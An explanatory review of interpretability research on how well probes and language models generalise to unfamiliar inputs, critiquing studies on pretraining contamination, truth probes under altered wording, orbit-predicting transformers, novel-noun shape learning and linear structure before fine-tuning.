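### Finding out what the model has seen

When developers publish the pretraining data, researchers can search it for their test items. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, did this with OLMo, a family of language models, and Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. They cut each test statement into 6-grams (runs of six tokens in a row) and looked up how often each one occurs in Dolma. If a statement has m of them, and the i-th occurs c(g_i) times, its score is

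score = log( (1/m) × Σ c(g_i) )

One common phrase can dominate this average. A statement of ten tokens has five 6-grams. If one of them occurs a million times in the corpus and the other four never occur, the average is 200,000, even though the full statement can't be in the corpus. If each of the five occurs 100 times, the average is only 100, but the full statement may well be in the corpus.

Counts of shared n-grams also miss reworded copies. A model that has read "Munich is a city in Germany" has seen the answer to a test item that says "The German city of Munich", although the two share no 6-gram. Finding a copy shows contamination, the presence of test items in the pretraining data, but finding none is much weaker evidence against it.

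Most developers don't publish their data, so researchers often use perplexity instead, which measures how surprising a text is to the model. For a text of N tokens u_1 to u_N, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(u_i | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Haller and colleagues found a correlation of −0.69 between perplexity and the count-based score across a dozen versions of one dataset, so the two measures agree only partly.

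Perplexity also depends on how the text is split into tokens. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the word is a single token, its perplexity is 1,000. If the word is three tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each of the others a probability of 1, the word's probability is the same but its perplexity is 10. Unfamiliar text can therefore look familiar if its words split into several tokens and the later ones are easy to predict from the first.

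A deeper problem is that perplexity is calculated from the predictions of the model being tested. A model that has learned general patterns will predict some new text well, giving it low perplexity. If researchers count only high-perplexity text as unfamiliar, they leave out some of the cases where the model generalised best.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) used counts from the Dolma corpus to estimate how often the names of particular places, people and companies appeared in the training data of eleven models. This is reasonable for names, because a name that is common in one large collection of text is probably common in others. It would work less well for whole sentences, which may appear in one collection but not another.

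Researchers can be sure that test inputs are new if they train the model on data they made themselves. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image classifiers to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape. For example, four colours and four shapes make 16 combinations, and they might train the network on eight of them and test it on the other eight.

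More images of the same combinations did not help the networks with new ones, but more varied combinations did. With enough variety, the activations became roughly additive, so that the vector for a red square was the vector for "red" plus the vector for "square". An additive code extends to new cases by arithmetic:

blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle

Uselis and colleagues prove that if the network's code for colour and shape is exactly additive, two combinations for each colour and each shape are enough to get all the others right. With less variety in the training data, they found an intermediate stage at which colour and shape were readable but the code was not yet additive. They measured readability with probes trained on all the combinations, including those the network had never seen. Such a probe can succeed even if the network's own classifier would fail on a new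 combination.

Models trained on a synthetic corpus are usually small and their tasks artificial, so the results may not hold for large language models.

### Moving a probe and retraining a probe

Researchers can use probes on unfamiliar data in two ways. They can train a probe on one dataset and apply it unchanged to another, which tests whether that probe still works. Or they can train a new probe on the unfamiliar data, which tests whether the model's activations still separate the two classes there.

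A probe that fails on a new dataset may have learned the wrong cue, like the evaluation-awareness probes that followed the format of the prompt. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model's answer was correct, using seven datasets of questions. The probes did clearly worse on datasets they had not been trained on, especially when the type of question also changed, for instance from short answers to multiple choice. The drop was generally larger for more complex probes. A probe trained on the dataset it would be tested on did much better, so the activations did carry the information, and the brittleness that Srey and colleagues rightly describe is in the probes.

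*How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) reports both experiments for Llama-2-13b-chat, an older language model. It used 18 datasets, on subjects from the locations of cities to the tone of product reviews. For each dataset, it divided the accuracy of a probe trained on a different dataset by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. Of the probes on middle and late layers, 36% scored above 80% on this measure, and the best one averaged 92.8%.

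These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret, because the measure doesn't correct for chance. On yes-or-no items, a coin flip scores 80% (50 / 62.5) if the best local probe gets 62.5% right, but only about 51% if that probe gets 99% right. Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies before dividing would fix this.

If a probe still works on material very different from what it was trained on, that is good evidence that the model uses a similar code for both, but a probe's failure on the new material is poor evidence that the codes differ.

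### True statements in unfamiliar forms

Haller and colleagues wanted to test the activations, so they trained new probes on every version of their data. They asked whether the activations of ten language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, separate true statements from false ones when the wording is unusual. They changed the statements in five ways:

- adding one to five typing errors
- inserting stray punctuation, at intervals from 25 characters down to 5
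- negating the statement, which also reverses its truth
- reordering the words in the manner of Yoda from *Star Wars*, as in "In Germany, Munich is"
- translating it into French or Spanish by machine.

The study used a linear probe, a non-linear probe, and a third method that asks the model whether a statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, all three had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on a set of simple true and false statements before these were altered. The AUROC fell as the average perplexity of the altered statements rose. The standardised slopes were −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the non-linear probe and −0.64 for the model's answers, although the paper's appendix swaps the first two values.

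The slopes are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. When a regression has one predictor and both variables are standardised, the slope equals the correlation and can't be below −1. Some reported slopes are far lower, such as −5.30 for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, so they must be on a different scale. It is therefore risky to conclude that the largest model was the least robust. Typing errors may reduce the probability of a text less under a larger model, in which case the same loss of AUROC would produce a steeper slope.

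The decline was also less universal than the paper suggests. For Gemma-3 4B, the non-linear probe's slope did not differ clearly from zero on any of the four datasets. A flat slope can mean that the model is robust or that the probe had little accuracy to lose. Haller and colleagues therefore left Llama 3.2 1B, whose AUROC was only 0.59 at the start, out of their comparison of model sizes.

The decline was steeper on the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in their original form, where the non-linear probe's slope was −0.67, compared with −0.53 on all the questions. Contamination might contribute to this. MMLU is a public benchmark, so models may have seen some questions with their answers, and rewording those questions would remove the benefit of having memorised them.

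Perplexity does not fully explain the pattern. Translation hardly raised perplexity, but relative to that rise it lowered the AUROC more than the other changes did. Topics with low perplexity were also not reliably more robust. Separability was largely preserved for electrical engineering, which had high perplexity, but fell sharply for American history, which had lower perplexity.

### Damage to the concept or to the reading

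Haller and colleagues conclude that models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to the pretraining data. But a model has to recognise the words in a sentence before it can judge whether the sentence is true. If a typing error prevents it from recognising "Munich", it can't tell whether the city is in Germany, however general its representation of truth is.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training a second probe to identify the city from the same altered statements. If both probes become less accurate, the alterations probably disrupt how the model reads the statements. If the model still identifies the city and the country but the truth probe fails, the alterations more likely disrupt how the model represents truth. Researchers could also check whether the model can correct the typing errors when asked.

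Some of the changes may also make the labels wrong. A typing error can turn "Iran" into "Iraq", and machine translation may change a sentence's meaning. Testing people on the altered statements would show how much of the decline comes from such errors.

The probes' location matters too. They always read the last token, and reordering a sentence changes which word that is. Haller and colleagues also chose the layer where probes did best on the original statements and used the same layer for the altered ones. *Layer by layer, module by module*, a study of image models, found that probes do worse in deeper layers mainly because the test data differ from the pretraining data. If the same is true of language models, a probe on another layer might have separated the altered statements better.

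Negation shows the opposite problem, where retraining the probe can hide a failure. Neither the linear nor the non-linear probe lost accuracy on negated statements, and Haller and colleagues take this to mean that the representations are robust to negation. But the probes could do just as well if the representations left out the word "not" and encoded only whether Munich is in Germany. Every negated statement has the opposite label from the original, so a probe retrained on negated statements could simply reverse its weights. We would therefore expect an AUROC of 0.96 whether or not the representations encode negation.

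Applying the original probe to the negated statements would show whether the model represents only the unnegated fact, in which case the AUROC should fall to about 0.04, or the truth of the whole sentence, in which case it should stay high. Training a linear probe on both negated and ordinary statements would also distinguish these possibilities, because a linear probe that read only the unnegated fact could not classify both kinds correctly. The model's own answers got worse on negated statements, which is a reason to run these tests.

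The study is good evidence that these models judge truth better in some wordings than in others, but weaker evidence about which step fails.

### Orbits without forces

Researchers can also test a model on an unfamiliar task with familiar inputs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems drawn from the same distribution, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

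There are two well-known ways to predict an orbit. Kepler described orbits as ellipses, so a network could fit an ellipse to the earlier positions and continue the curve. Newton explained them by a force that depends on the masses of the planet and the star and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer further to predict forces, to test whether it had learned something like Newton's law. They gave it 1% of the true forces on the planets in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on a larger set of solar systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the predictions. They got five different formulas from five samples of solar systems, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance.

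The training examples did not cause the failure. A simple method was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and it predicted each force from the most similar examples. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues made sure that the pretraining data included solar systems like ours. The experiment therefore tests whether the network can reuse what it learned for a new purpose, not whether it can handle unfamiliar orbits.

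They also developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend a few examples in one way rather than another. In the board game Othello, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, the test works like this:

1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train a copy of the network further on 100 game sequences, each labelled according to its board.
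3. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels.

If the network extends the examples according to the board, two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same prediction. Two sequences that lead to different boards should often get different ones. Write φ(x) for the board after sequence x and m(x) for the prediction. The two measures are

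respecting state = P( m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

distinguishing state = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

Different boards get the same random label half the time, so a perfect learner would score only 0.5 on the second measure. The researchers rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

Ordinary probes can read many properties from a network without changing it, but they can't show which ones the network relies on. The inductive bias probe changes the network's weights, then tests which inputs the network treats as alike, using only its outputs.

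A transformer trained on Othello games predicted a legal move 99.9% of the time, but scored only 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A transformer with no pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. The pretrained transformer scored 0.46 at telling two boards apart when they allowed the same legal moves, and 0.63 when they did not. This makes sense because predicting a legal move does not require knowing the whole board.

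A network can score low on the inductive bias probe even if pretraining has taught it something useful about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict which player had more pieces, the pretrained one was right 95.6% of the time and the one without pretraining 75.4%, although the probe had not ranked the pretrained one higher.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, suggest that the failure with forces was partly due to how the transformer received its inputs. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. The tokens' vectors started out random, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. When Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe to recover the coordinates from the learned vectors, it explained only 86% of the variation. They argue that a network with such a rough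 map of space can't calculate distances accurately enough to work out the force.

New transformers were trained on the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with a little noise added to make long predictions more stable. The number of earlier positions available to a transformer made a large difference. The table shows how much of the variation linear probes explained at the best layer.

| Positions the transformer could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
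|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the transformer with the short context learned Newton's method and the one with the long context learned Kepler's. The probe results support a more cautious conclusion, because the probes recovered each quantity fairly well from both networks. All the simulated planets orbited a star of the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position, and a network could encode it without representing any masses. Liu and colleagues ran no interventions to check what the predictions depended on.

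They expect a network that uses forces to generalise further, but they call this speculation and did not test it on unfamiliar orbits. On familiar orbits, the transformers with a longer context made smaller errors, so choosing a network by its accuracy there would have favoured the method they expect to generalise less well.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at 10 of them, and asked it to predict the force at the rest. The predictions were mostly poor. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so a model could have failed even if it could apply Newton's law when told that a problem was about forces.

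### Nouns that nobody could know

A test of generalisation also needs questions that a learner with the right abstraction could answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, studied whether small language models learn that objects with the same name tend to have the same shape. Children learn this early, so after seeing one object with a new name, they expect others with that name to have the same shape.

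Cacioli trained models with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters on invented sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". Every blicket has the same shape ("mundi"), while its colour ("zeppo") and texture ("frell") vary. To pass the test, a model had to give the correct shape word a higher probability than another shape word. Across 120 training runs, the models were right 100% of the time on nouns from their training data and about 50% to 52% of the time on new nouns, where guessing gives 50%. Cacioli concludes that the models memorised examples without learning the general rule.

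The new-noun items can't show this, because a learner had no way to work out the answers. Cacioli assigned one of ten shape words to each new noun. The models had never seen these nouns, and the items gave no examples of their use, so knowing that every noun has a fixed shape would not reveal which shape a "zull" has. A learner that fully understood the rule would score 50% on average, the same as one that had only memorised examples, so the result is no evidence either way.

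Cacioli also built a statistical model that does learn the rule from the same sentences. That model would do no better than chance on these items either, so it does not prove Cacioli's claim that the problem lies in how transformers learn.

In a fairer test, Cacioli put one example of a new noun before the question, such as a sentence saying that a zull is "sallo". The correct shape word's average rank then improved from 5.65 to 4.28. It improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun, so the models were mostly repeating a word they had just seen.

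This result is relevant, but it has another explanation. The vectors for the new nouns were untrained, and the models' activations for different new nouns were almost identical (average similarity about 0.999 out of 1). A model that can't tell two nouns apart can't learn something about only one of them. When Cacioli gave the new nouns the vectors of trained nouns, their activations became as distinct as usual. The one-example test would be much more informative with vectors like these and a question that makes the model choose between the example's shape and its colour.

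A linear probe identified the shapes of the trained nouns with 99.2% accuracy at layer 6. This shows that the models retained the associations they had learned. It is not evidence about new nouns, because the probe was never tested on their activations.

### Linear structure before further training

The strongest evidence that a probe can predict generalisation comes from Mehri and Schütze. They took 70 relations that language models learn in pretraining, such as the one between a place and its continent, and replaced each answer with a random animal. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They trained a model further on statements about some of the places, for example that the emblem of Paris in an imaginary novel shows a crab, and then tested it on places they had left out. The model could get Munich right if it used the fact that both cities are in Europe.

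Before this training, they measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer from the model's activations for each name. They call this the relation's "pre-linearity". In each of eleven models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, relations with higher pre-linearity generalised better, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.92.

The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how well the model could state the original facts, how many answers and training examples there were, and how often the names occurred in Dolma. Squaring these figures, pre-linearity explains 49% to 67% of the variation left after these controls. The results were almost the same with different random labels and with other kinds of words in place of animals.

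A model's ability to state a fact was a weaker predictor of generalisation. The correlation was 0.63 to 0.74, and it fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for pre-linearity. A model may therefore know a set of facts but have trouble generalising from them.

The models' mistakes also resembled the probe's. If a model answers "zebra" for Munich, for example, it has given the word that stands for Asia. The probe's three most likely answers included the model's wrong answer in 21.5% of such cases, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the mistakes at random. The original model's three most likely answers included it in 11.5% of cases, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

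Part of this success may come from how similar the two tasks are. The probe learns to sort places into continents from the same examples that the model later uses to sort them into animals. Training the probe is a small-scale version of the further training, so the result should be a good guide to how easily the model can learn the grouping. The study did not vary how linear a relation was, so it can't show that linearity causes generalisation or that the trained model uses the direction the probe found.

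Surface features could help both the probe and the model. For example, a surname's spelling may reveal a person's native language even if the model knows nothing about that person. Mehri and Schütze left out two relations that were explicitly about spelling, but their controls do not cover clues in the names. A classifier given only the letters of each name would show how much these clues contribute.

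This study shows generalisation from some members of a group to others. It doesn't show generalisation beyond the pretraining data, in the sense used in the generalisation claim, because the model had already learned from that data which continent Munich is in. Only the animal labels and the imaginary novel were new. To go further, researchers could test places that appeared in the news after the model's pretraining ended, and give the model a short description of each.

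Even so, this is more useful than a layer curve usually is, because someone about to train a model further on new facts can use a probe to estimate which of those facts the model will extend to other cases.

### What unfamiliar inputs reveal about familiar ones

If a network succeeds on inputs that really are new, it cannot be relying only on a table of stored answers, as the lookup network in the addition example does. But its success does not show which procedure it uses, since a network could predict a new orbit equally well by using ellipses or by calculating forces.

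Correct answers on new inputs also don't show that a network uses its general procedure for every familiar input. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, using training data in which 5% of the sums had wrong answers. The trained models answered new sums almost perfectly but also reproduced the wrong answers from training. A researcher who tested only new sums would not have guessed that the models were recalling answers to some of the training sums.

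Partway through training, the models gave the correct answers to the mislabelled sums, although they had never seen those answers. They learned the wrong ones later. The finished models still computed at least part of the correct answer before replacing it with the memorised one. Du and colleagues showed this by applying the final readout to earlier layers. After layer 2, it gave the correct first digit for about half of the mislabelled sums. After layer 3, it gave the memorised wrong digit for nearly all of them.

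Du and colleagues then tested whether the memorised answers depended on this general computation. They used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", where a model has to identify the mentor to work out the correct answer. When they removed the mentor's identity from the activations, the memorised answers also became considerably less likely, even though a model could recall a memorised wrong answer to the whole question without identifying the mentor. A real network can therefore combine the methods that the lookup network and the adding network use separately.

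A network can fail on unfamiliar inputs even if its general procedure is sound. For example, it may have learned how to add but be unable to read "12" as an input. The typing errors and the transformer's rough map of space may have caused failures of this kind. Further training may also have taught a model a different rule from the one the researchers intended.

A network's failure on a test is evidence against a proposed mechanism to the extent that a network using that mechanism should have succeeded. A network that predicts orbits by calculating forces should learn to predict forces easily, so the failure Vafa and colleagues found is evidence against that mechanism. The failure is unsurprising if the network instead predicts orbits by continuing an ellipse, which does not require calculating forces.
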